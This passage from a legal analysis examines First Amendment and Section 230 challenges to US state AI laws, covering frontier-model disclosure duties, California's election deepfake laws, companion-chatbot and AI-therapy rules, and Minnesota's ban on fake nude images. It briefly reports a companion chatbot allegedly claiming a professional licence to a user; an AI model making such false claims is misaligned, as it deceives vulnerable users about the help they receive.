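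In the California case, the Ninth Circuit treated a platform's choice of whether to define a category as an opinion on a controversial subject. Under the approach Cronan followed, a platform that reports its existing rules is giving facts about its service, even if the rules concern a controversy. That approach seems more convincing when a company can answer that it has no definition of extremism. The Ninth Circuit's view has more force when the headings themselves push a platform to moderate what the state dislikes, as X complained in both states.

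A challenge to SB 53 would normally be heard in California and a challenge to the RAISE Act in New York, so nearly identical clauses could be upheld in one state and struck down in the other. X can appeal Cronan's ruling.

### From the safest clause to the most exposed

The basic facts in the transparency report are the safest from a free speech challenge. Release dates, supported languages and conditions of use tell customers what they are getting, and even the *X Corp.* panel was willing to let states require terms of service. New York's disclosure statement is also factual, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. A developer could argue that this amounts to a licence to speak. That argument is weak if the office has to accept any complete filing,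 and matters more where a government controls releases.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements should also survive, at least for marketing and published reports, where it works like ordinary consumer protection law. It is more open to challenge elsewhere, because it covers any such statement about catastrophic risk and so could reach contributions to public debate, such as a chief executive's newspaper article arguing that fears of runaway AI are overblown. Both laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect most such articles.

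Confidential incident reports describe events that have already happened, like the reports regulators have long collected about plane crashes and the side effects of medicines. Confidentiality reduces the burden, but after the children's code ruling it does not remove the First Amendment question. Most of the definition of an incident is based on facts such as a death or an injury. The exception is deception by a model, where the developer has to judge whether the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

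Holding a developer to its own framework mainly regulates conduct. If the company promised to encrypt its model weights and did not, the state would be punishing poor security. The duty comes closer to regulating speech if the framework promises that a model will refuse certain requests, because the state would then be policing the model's output by enforcing that promise. Florida tried something similar when it required platforms to apply their moderation rules consistently. A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by promising less, which may be a bigger problem for safety than any lawsuit.

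The duty to publish a framework is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because the state chooses the topics. A description of existing security practices is factual, but a developer that thinks rogue models are science fiction must still explain how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight. The developer could answer that it considers the risk negligible and sets its own thresholds. Neither law dictates the answer, whereas SB 261 required companies to follow a framework that the state prescribed. But *X Corp.* suggests that being made to address a topic the state chose may itself be a free speech injury.

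The duties most likely to fail a free speech challenge are those to publish summaries of risk assessments and to justify changes to a safety framework. If a company tests whether its model helps novices make a nerve agent, the number who got further with the model than without it is a fact about the product. The conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable combines a prediction about what strangers will do with a value judgement, much as a climate-risk report does. A justification is even harder to present as fact because it consists of the company's reasons. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use are vulnerable too, because they also report assessments.

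If a court applied strict scrutiny to these duties, the states would have a more compelling interest than California had in *X Corp.*, because few interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths. The dispute would be about whether the states had less restrictive alternatives. The judges in the climate case thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly. Developers would point to the frameworks they had already published voluntarily, and New York would cite its legislature's finding that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. Developers would like direct regulation less, because it would require safety measures instead of descriptions of them.

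## California's election deepfake laws: a duty to label or remove

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers publish documents about their models. Two California laws of September 2024 instead covered deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people made with AI, and gave AI developers no duties. Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839) regulated people who distribute election deepfakes, and Assembly Bill 2655 (AB 2655) regulated the platforms that host them. The lawsuits over these laws matter to developers because both laws relied on labels, which some legislators now want AI generators to add automatically.

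An Assembly committee was already studying AB 2655 in April 2024, but debate soon centred on one video. Christopher Kohls posts political humour as "Mr Reagan" and has about 360,000 YouTube subscribers. On 26 July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk's post sharing the video on X drew over 100 million views. Two days later Governor Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal. He signed both bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X Corp. later joined the litigation, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

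### What the two laws required

AB 2839 barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing election material that contained "materially deceptive" audio or video, meaning digital fakes that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It covered fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of officials or voting equipment reasonably likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election and in some cases lasted until 60 days after it. Anyone who received such a fake could sue the distributor for damages. Satirists had to label their fakes as manipulated, and candidates who faked themselves also needed a label.

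AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let Californians report deepfakes, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove banned material within 72 hours. From six months before the vote until the 120-day period began, platforms only had to label such material. Candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to enforce these duties, but nobody could sue a platform for removing too much. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) argues that this would have pushed platforms to delete anything doubtful. One example is a clip, posted by Harris's campaign, in which JD Vance says that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stopped just before he added "but not me and not Donald Trump". Vance spoke every word in it, so a moderator would have had to decide within three days whether the cut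 made it a fake.

### Why the ban failed

Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended nearly all of AB 2839 two weeks after Newsom signed it, in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). California had compared the law to the rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that those rules require real harm, whereas AB 2839 punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and treated damage to something as vague as "electoral prospects" as a harm.

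Mendez made the ruling permanent the following August in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He added that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it prohibited fakes that made a candidate look worse but allowed those that made her look better. He held that a viewpoint-based law is invalid in every use, so this finding also removed the obstacle to facial challenges that had stopped NetChoice in *Moody*.

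Both sides accepted that strict scrutiny applied, because the law restricted political speech. Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. He cited a robocall before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. The law failed because the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. Mendez suggested several:

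- using existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement;
- punishing only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation;
- covering only checkable facts, such as when and how to vote;
- letting only the candidates whom a fake had harmed sue;
- relying on fact-checking, or paying for public education about AI.

The case for fact-checking is the most doubtful. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter them. Mendez preferred the challengers' expert, who pointed to xAI's Grok and to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X. Lyons, who writes for AEI, agrees in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (2025) that private corrections are a sounder answer than state policing of truth. But a correction on X does not reach someone who hears a fake on the phone the day before a vote. A narrow law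 against voter interference would deal with the New Hampshire call better than fact-checking. It might not cover the fake recording of a candidate seeming to admit rigging the vote, which circulated days before an election in Slovakia. The candidate could sue for defamation, but would probably not get a judgment until long after the election.

The court also found the law too vague. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether Kohls's video was illegal, although Newsom had announced that he was signing a bill against videos like it.

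### The label that filled the screen

California argued that satirists could still publish if they labelled their work. Mendez wrote in 2025 that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". The label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in text at least as large as the largest text anywhere else in it. Kohls's video used large lettering, as campaign advertisements often do, so a label of that size covered the entire frame, and he could have shrunk it only by shrinking his own titles.

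The state asked Judge Mendez to apply the more lenient test courts use for campaign finance rules, such as those requiring advertisements to say who paid for them. He refused because satirists do creative work, and he applied strict scrutiny under *Riley* and *NIFLA*. The label would probably have failed a milder test as well. Mendez cited a Ninth Circuit decision that a San Francisco warning taking up 20% of an advertisement was too burdensome.

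California then offered to drop the size rule. Mendez thought this would leave a stranger law, because jokes would need a label while fakes made to deceive voters would not. His objection was to labelling satire alone, which he contrasted with a duty to label all materially deceptive content. In 2024 he had written that labels "could pass constitutional muster" if the state drew the rule narrowly enough. He had also let stand a requirement that audio recordings carry a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes, but he struck it down in 2025 because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves.

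The orders did not block a separate California rule that requires candidates and political action committees to disclose AI in their advertisements. That rule was still law after the first injunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). It is closer to a notice of who paid for an advertisement, so a court would have more reason to apply the campaign finance test.

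### Why the platform law fell to Section 230

X and Rumble challenged AB 2655 under the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under Section 230, no one may treat an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user defames someone on X, the victim can sue the user but generally not X. States may not enforce laws that conflict with this rule.

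Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025. Everyone agreed that X and Rumble were online services whose users had supplied the videos, so the only question was whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. He held that it did, because removing posts is what publishers do and adding a label is similar to editing. The reporting duty depended on the duties to label and remove, so it was invalid too. "No parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged," he said, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) left the First Amendment claims undecided. Judges usually avoid a constitutional question when a statute settles the case.

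California has appealed. According to X, the state argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it gives them no choice about what to remove and only makes them obey the law. X replies that every statute makes people obey the law, and that Section 230 forbids taking that choice away from a publisher. X seems to have the better argument, and a state Senate committee had warned that a Section 230 challenge was likely. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

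Section 230 is in some ways a stronger basis for a challenge than the First Amendment. A state can save a speech restriction by proving a compelling interest and drafting carefully, but neither would help it under Section 230. However, Congress can amend the statute at any time. Timing also matters. X and Rumble sued before anyone had enforced AB 2655 against them, whereas a platform that waits to be sued may have to go through a trial before it can appeal. This happened to Meta in August 2026, when Nguyen (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, dismissed its early appeal. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court ruled that Section 230 can defeat liability but does not prevent a lawsuit.

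AI developers will find Section 230 harder to use. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as its provider, and a company whose model draws a picture probably fits that description. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that a company that adds its own material loses some Section 230 protection but should gain First Amendment protection. The firm doubts that courts will always accept this. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds, and the firm reads his order as a sign that a company might lose one protection without gaining the other.

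### Minnesota, Montana and Hawaii

In Minnesota, Kohls challenged a 2023 law that makes it a crime to spread a deepfake close to an election without the consent of the person it shows, if the sender means to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Penalties reach five years in prison, and a convicted candidate for state or local office forfeits the office. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Kohls's video from Musk's account, sued with him.

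The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) did not rule on the First Amendment question. Judge Laura Provinzino held that Kohls could not sue because he labelled his videos as parody, so no reasonable person would believe them and the law did not apply to him. Franson could sue because her copy came through Musk's account without the label, but she had waited too long to claim that she needed urgent help. The Eighth Circuit agreed in February 2026, noting that she asked for an injunction 16 months after the law passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The law therefore remains in force, although neither court has decided whether it is constitutional.

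X brought its own case against the Minnesota law. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim in 2025 because X had not shown that it spreads deepfakes to sway elections. X had presented itself as indifferent to its users' motives, which put it outside a law that depends on intent, whereas AB 2655 had imposed duties on platforms regardless of their motives. Her ruling left X's First Amendment claim in place.

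In Montana, a regulator's letters gave the challengers the credible threat of enforcement that Kohls lacked in Minnesota. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, had posted flyers with AI-altered photographs of candidates holding pride flags and wearing badges with their preferred pronouns. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, to criticise support for a higher fuel tax, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), by the committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Candidates complained under a 2025 law that restricts deceptive AI content in the 60 days before an election and requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements that use AI. On the eve of the court hearing, the state's Commissioner of Political Practices conceded that the flyers were satire and promised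 to drop the complaints.

Judge Susan Watters still suspended the law for the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, on 16 September 2026. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reported that she thought their fear of enforcement was legitimate after what had happened during the primary. She found that the law was based on content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The disclaimers applied only to negative advertisements, so the law was one-sided in the same way as AB 2839.

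Her order protects only the two plaintiffs, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges usually may not grant relief to people outside a lawsuit. Mendez's 2025 injunction also covers only the named plaintiffs. A Montana candidate who sends similar flyers would have to bring her own case, although she could cite Watters's reasoning. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a third judge struck down a Hawaii law on deceptive election media in January 2026. That law required only a "risk" of harm to a candidate, which the judge called speculative, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

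### Visible labels and hidden marks

These laws dealt with fakes after someone had made them. A state can also require the AI generator to mark everything it produces, and the mark need not be visible. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people cannot. Provenance data are a record attached to the file, stating, for example, which system made it and when. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which Newsom also signed in September 2024, requires large generators to offer users a visible label on images, video and audio, and to embed a hidden disclosure whether the user wants one or not.

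If Kohls had made his video with such a generator, the hidden mark would not have covered any of the frame or interrupted the satire, so the objection that defeated California's satire label would not apply. The developer would also be making the statement instead of the satirist. The duty applies equally to a fake video of Harris and a picture of a cat, so a court would have less reason to call it a rule about politics or viewpoint.

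A challenger could still argue that the mark is compelled speech. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the mark counts as commercial speech, as in xAI's appeal over training data. If disclosing what went into a model is commercial speech, disclosing which model made a picture probably is too.

The state would also have to show that hidden marks work. A voter who answers a robocall hears no watermark, and a screenshot removes provenance data. The state's best argument is that the marks help journalists and platforms expose fakes quickly. Marking would support the fact-checking Mendez recommended and restrict far less speech than a ban.

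A visible label on every output would be harder to defend. A small "AI" in the corner of an image would avoid the size problem and not single out satire, but it would still make a political cartoonist publish words she did not choose. SB 942 avoids this by letting users decide whether to add a visible label. A similar problem would arise if a state made platforms read the hidden marks and display a warning beside political posts. Platforms could then also invoke Section 230, since Mendez treated adding a label as editing.

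Hidden marks raise a separate concern about anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A mark that names only the AI system does not identify the author. But SB 942 also requires a unique identifier. If a developer can match it to a user's account, a satirist could argue that the state has forced her to identify herself.

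## Companion-chatbot laws: notices, health warnings and limits on conversation

California's SB 243 addresses the risk that people will mistake a chatbot for a person, or come to depend on one they know is a machine. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. By June 2026, eleven states had chatbot laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

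Companion-chatbot laws require companies to give notices and health warnings and to restrict what their chatbots say. Each duty raises different free speech objections, so a court could uphold one and strike down another in the same statute.

### What SB 243 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it, so it could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that cannot talk about mental health, self-harm, sex or anything else outside the game. A challenger could argue that this last exclusion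 makes the whole law content-based, since the law's reach depends partly on which subjects a character can discuss.

Operators of companion chatbots in California must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must have a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. They must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

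If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027 it must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, legal fees and a court order.

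*Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the California Legislature, described the bill's aim as reducing "emotional manipulation", particularly in how chatbots respond to users who talk about suicide. An earlier version would also have stopped chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the child-safety group Common Sense Media supported that version, and an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it, according to a legislative committee analysis. Legislators later replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and some games, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

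Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for eating disorders as well as suicide. Oregon requires companies to prevent their chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington also restricts romantic role-play with minors, as one of several "manipulative engagement techniques". Users can sue in Oregon, Washington and California, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects in *The Rest of the West* that many companies will have to comply with all three laws.

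### Why there is no lawsuit yet

No one appears to have challenged SB 243 or the laws that followed it, although NetChoice has sued over many state laws on social media. One reason may be that SB 243 lets injured users sue, whereas a company that wants to block a statute in advance normally sues the official who would enforce it. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), about a Texas abortion law that private citizens enforced, the Supreme Court held that clinics could not sue the state's attorney general, judges or court clerks to prevent such lawsuits. The obstacle in California is smaller, because the attorney general could probably enforce SB 243 through the Unfair Competition Law.

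Companies have also tried to influence the bills before they pass. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for NPR that technology companies want wording that exempts some of their key products. A company with an exemption has little reason to sue, so the first ruling on SB 243 may come in a damages case, where a developer raises the First Amendment as a defence after a user is hurt.

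### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The plain notice is the easiest duty to defend. For adults, SB 243 requires it only where a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human. A notice on every chatbot answer would be hard to justify. Correcting that mistake prevents deception, so California could rely on *Zauderer* even if the courts confine that test to misleading commercial speech. Operators also choose the wording and size of the notice, as long as it is clear and conspicuous, whereas the clinics in *NIFLA* had to print a government script.

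A developer could still object that a conversation is not an advertisement. That objection is weaker for companion apps than for other chatbots, because mistaking a Character for a real person may lead a lonely customer to keep paying.

FIRE objects that blanket notices cover many ordinary conversations in which no one needs them. This criticism applies better to Washington's law, which also requires reminders for adults, than to California's general notice. It also applies to California's rule for minors, since a sixteen-year-old who uses an app to write a vampire story probably knows that the vampire is software. The state can answer that children may know this and still become attached to the chatbot, and that a one-line notice puts almost no burden on the company.

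The three-hour reminder is a little more vulnerable because it contains advice as well as a fact. "This chatbot is not human" describes the product, but "take a break" expresses the state's view of what a teenager should do. A court could strike out the advice and leave the fact. Even the advice is a much lighter burden than Virginia's daily time limits on minors' use of social media, because a teenager can dismiss California's reminder and go on talking. A federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on 27 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia’s social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026).

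Age checks have caused problems for other child-safety laws, and FIRE argues that they burden the right to speak and listen anonymously. California's SB 243 does not require them, because its extra duties apply only to users the company knows are minors. A fourteen-year-old who claims to be nineteen may therefore get only the protections for adults.

### Warnings that a product harms health

A company seldom disputes that its chatbot is a machine, but it may well dispute that it damages children's minds. No court has ruled on a health warning for chatbots, so the closest guide is the litigation over social media.

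A 2024 Colorado law required platforms either to tell minors how social media affects the developing brain or to regularly notify them of how long they had been online and whether they were using the platform during normal sleeping hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). The platforms had to rely on peer-reviewed research or the state's "resource bank". Judge William Martínez suspended the requirement in *NetChoice v. Weiser* in November 2025.

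Calvert (2026) explains the reasoning in *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, an article for AEI. Martínez refused to apply *Zauderer* because the messages were not advertisements, proposed no transaction, and gave the platforms "no economic motivation" to convey them. He also thought the messages expressed opinions on a disputed question. Applying strict scrutiny, he assumed that Colorado had a compelling interest but found that the state could have given minors the information itself or offered platforms an incentive to do so.

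The argument about economic motivation is the weakest part of this reasoning, since few manufacturers want to warn customers about their own products. The point about disputed opinion is stronger. The alternatives Martínez suggested show why the choice of test matters. A government can nearly always publish its own message, so few compulsory warnings would survive if courts always counted that as a less restrictive option.

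Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit in December 2025. Eighteen attorneys general from both parties filed a brief supporting the state in May 2026. They argued that states have a compelling interest in protecting children from products designed to maximise their use, and that excessive use makes young people more susceptible to depression, anxiety and self-harm. The Tenth Circuit does not appear to have ruled.

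California's Assembly Bill 56 (AB 56) goes further than Colorado's law because it prescribes the message. The label for users under eighteen cites the US Surgeon General and states that social media is "associated with" "significant mental health harms" and has not been shown to be safe for young people. Minors must see it when they first open a platform each day, again after three hours, and then every hour, according to the National Law Review. The later warnings last thirty seconds, and users cannot skip them. In October 2026 NetChoice sued, arguing that the state may not force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). It filed a similar suit in New York on 13 November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*) and was already challenging a Minnesota law that it says requires a warning every time any user opens a site.

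In its *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), Minnesota compares social media companies to tobacco companies, which also challenged warning labels under the First Amendment. The comparison helps the state in one respect, because in 2024 the Fifth Circuit found graphic cigarette warnings factual and upheld them under *Zauderer*, although they were meant to discourage smoking. But the evidence that smoking causes cancer is overwhelming, while researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does and to whom. Calvert's *The Right Not to Speak* (2026) calls California's warning subjective for this reason.

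Three Ninth Circuit decisions are likely to matter most for AB 56. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley*, a required notice about phones and federal radiation guidelines survived partly because each sentence was literally true. The notice told customers to consult the phone's manual and did not say that phones cause cancer. Berkeley's original version also said the risk was greater for children, but the city dropped that sentence after a trial judge blocked it.

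California had less success with cancer warnings under Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the court refused to allow new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings on food. The standard warning said that California "knows" the chemical to cause cancer. The state used "knows" in a technical sense based largely on animal studies, but an ordinary shopper would conclude that the food was dangerous.

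The glyphosate case, *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), is the most difficult precedent for defenders of AB 56. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed the weedkiller as probably carcinogenic, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. California proposed a longer warning that mentioned both positions, but the court rejected it because its overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe, which was at best disputed. A warning can therefore be too controversial for *Zauderer* even if it accurately reports what an official body has said.

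California will probably argue that AB 56 resembles the phone notice, since the Surgeon General did issue a warning and "associated with" is weaker than "causes". But teenagers are unlikely to notice that distinction, and the warning is about harm to their health, while the phone notice was about compliance with a technical guideline. The length of the later warnings adds to the burden. Under the glyphosate ruling, NetChoice is more likely to win unless the state can show wide scientific agreement.

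SB 243's statement that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" is easier to defend than either social media law. It makes no claim about depression or brain development. The company need not endorse a study and can add that most teenagers use the product safely. The statement is still a judgement, because "suitable" has no technical meaning, but it is more like a film's age rating than a health warning. If California changed it to say that chatbots cause dependence or suicide, the state would need evidence, which is harder to find for chatbots than for social media because fewer researchers have studied them and the products change every few months.

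### What a chatbot may say to a child

The rules on self-harm affect adults too, and they pose the hardest question about SB 243 because they concern the conversation itself. Courts have disagreed about whether states can punish people for encouraging suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court held that Minnesota could punish assisting a suicide, but not merely encouraging or advising it. In Massachusetts, Michelle Carter told her boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide, and he died. The state's highest court upheld her manslaughter conviction in 2019 and rejected her First Amendment defence.

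A law that forbade a chatbot to coach a particular user towards death would be close to the Carter case. SB 243 uses the much wider phrase "suicide content", which might include a discussion of *Hamlet* or a conversation with a widow whose husband killed himself. California lets terminally ill adults obtain drugs to end their lives and does not legally class this as suicide, but a cautious developer might still have its model refuse questions about it. The state's best defence is that SB 243 only requires a protocol, which each company can write narrowly. The risk of over-blocking comes from the damages suits, because a jury that has just heard about a death may find a narrow protocol inadequate.

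The crisis-referral requirement is easier to defend. A suicide hotline is not controversial in the way abortion was in *NIFLA*, and the duty applies only after the user has expressed suicidal thoughts.

For minors, the starting point is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to children. Justice Scalia refused to extend the exception for sexual material to violence, since children have long read violent stories such as *Grimm's Fairy Tales*. He was also not persuaded by the argument that players take part in the action, or by studies showing only a correlation between violent games and aggression.

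SB 243's clause on sexual images fits the exception that *Brown* left in place. The Supreme Court strengthened that exception in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the state could keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. California's clause does not even require an age check. Its ban on telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct is close to existing laws against soliciting children.

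Oregon's rule against simulated romance is much more vulnerable to challenge. Romance is not obscene for teenagers, and a state could not ban shops from selling them love stories or dating games. *Paxton* gives states little support for restricting material that is lawful for children. Calvert similarly reads *Weiser* as a warning that states cannot escape strict scrutiny just by saying a law protects minors online.

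Some judges have been more receptive to child-safety laws since *Paxton*. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check and parental-consent law for social media while the litigation continued, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on a similar law. Masnick (2026), in the Techdirt post *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, argues that the Sixth Circuit gave in to a moral panic and that approval of age checks is spreading far beyond pornography. But those laws restrict access to a platform, while Oregon's rule limits what a character may say to teenage users.

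Oregon's best argument is that a chatbot, unlike a love story, adapts to one child, remembers her secrets and responds when she tries to leave. Justice Alito thought in *Brown* that new games might affect children differently from books, but only Chief Justice Roberts joined his opinion. Of the five justices in the *Brown* majority, only Kagan and Sotomayor took part in *Chiles*, so a later Court might be more willing to distinguish interactive products. The state would still need evidence that simulated romance harms teenagers, and a definition of "emotional dependence" clear enough for a company to know when friendliness becomes unlawful.

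One of Washington's restrictions on manipulation is narrower and easier to defend. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a chatbot may not ask a minor for gifts or purchases by presenting them as necessary to keep the relationship going. Such a request proposes a sale, so the more lenient test for restrictions on commercial speech applies. The claim that the relationship depends on a payment is also often misleading.

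EPIC and its allies would avoid much of this analysis by treating addictive features as design, not speech. The argument works for an unpredictable reward or a 3 a.m. notification, which a state can describe without mentioning anything the chatbot wrote. It doesn't work for a chatbot that writes "please don't leave me", because the harm comes from the words themselves. The dropped clause on unpredictable rewards might therefore have been easier to defend than Oregon's rule on romance.

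### Chatbots that act as therapists

Some states restrict chatbots that give mental health treatment. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, including through AI. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can cost $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that is not presented as therapy. Nevada also restricted AI mental health care in 2025, and a Tennessee law on AI and mental health took effect in July 2026, according to a list by WashU Law.

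*Chiles v. Salazar* seriously threatens such laws if a chatbot's output is speech, because a chatbot that offers therapy only talks, like the counsellor in that case. A state that barred chatbots from helping a teenager who wanted to change his sexual orientation, but allowed them to affirm it, would lose for the same reason as Colorado.

Illinois can defend its ban on AI therapy in two ways. The ban applies to every kind of AI therapy, whatever the advice, so it does not discriminate by viewpoint. It also regulates who may practise a profession, whereas Kaley Chiles already had a licence. Lower courts disagree about whether licensing rules get lenient review when the work consists of talking. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled for a retired Texas vet who emailed advice about animals he had never examined, holding that the state's physical examination requirement failed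 even intermediate scrutiny. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a case about volunteers who wanted to give free legal advice to people sued over debts, the Second Circuit treated New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice as content-neutral.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, Illinois would have to justify a ban that also covers good therapy chatbots. In a randomised trial at Dartmouth published in 2025, depression symptoms fell more among people who used a purpose-built chatbot than among people on a waiting list. Supporters of the ban can reply that a therapist who misses the signs of a suicide attempt may lose her licence, while a chatbot has no licence. That is a good reason to require supervision or safety testing, but a weaker one for a total ban, especially for patients who cannot afford a therapist.

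FIRE criticises proposals to stop developers from training chatbots to give "emotional support", because it regards such rules as direct control over the tone and content of answers. A chatbot that told a user it was sorry about her father's death might break such a rule. Illinois limits this problem by defining therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve mental health, but "improve" is broad, and a company cannot easily tell when advice about sleep or loneliness becomes treatment.

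A rule against false claims of a licence, like the claim a Character allegedly made to Sewell Setzer, is safer from a free speech challenge. The First Amendment does not protect a company that wins customers through such claims. California passed a separate law in 2025, AB 489, to stop AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence. Even such a rule needs to allow for fiction, since a user who asks for a scene in a psychiatrist's office expects the psychiatrist to be licensed.

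## Minnesota's ban on fake nude images: a duty to refuse

Companion-chatbot laws mostly let companies decide how their products avoid dangerous subjects. Minnesota's House File 1606 (HF 1606), which took effect on 1 August 2026, leaves makers of image software less choice because it bars their products from producing fake nude images for anyone. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photographs on request, sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, five days before the law took effect. The case, *X.AI v. Ellison*, raises the question of whether a state can order a model to refuse such requests.

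The bill followed complaints from women who had discovered that the same man had made fake nude pictures of them. Jessica Guistolise told a House committee that the man, her friend of more than twenty years, had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images and videos of her and over 80 other women. Another victim, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work. The House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1, and the Senate by 65 to 0.

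### What the law forbids

Minnesota's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, as enacted, defines "nudify" by two conditions. The software must produce an image or video "altered or generated to depict an intimate part not depicted in" an original picture of an identifiable person. The result must also be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the body part is that person's. The ban therefore does not cover an obvious cartoon of a naked governor or a brightened photograph of someone already topless.

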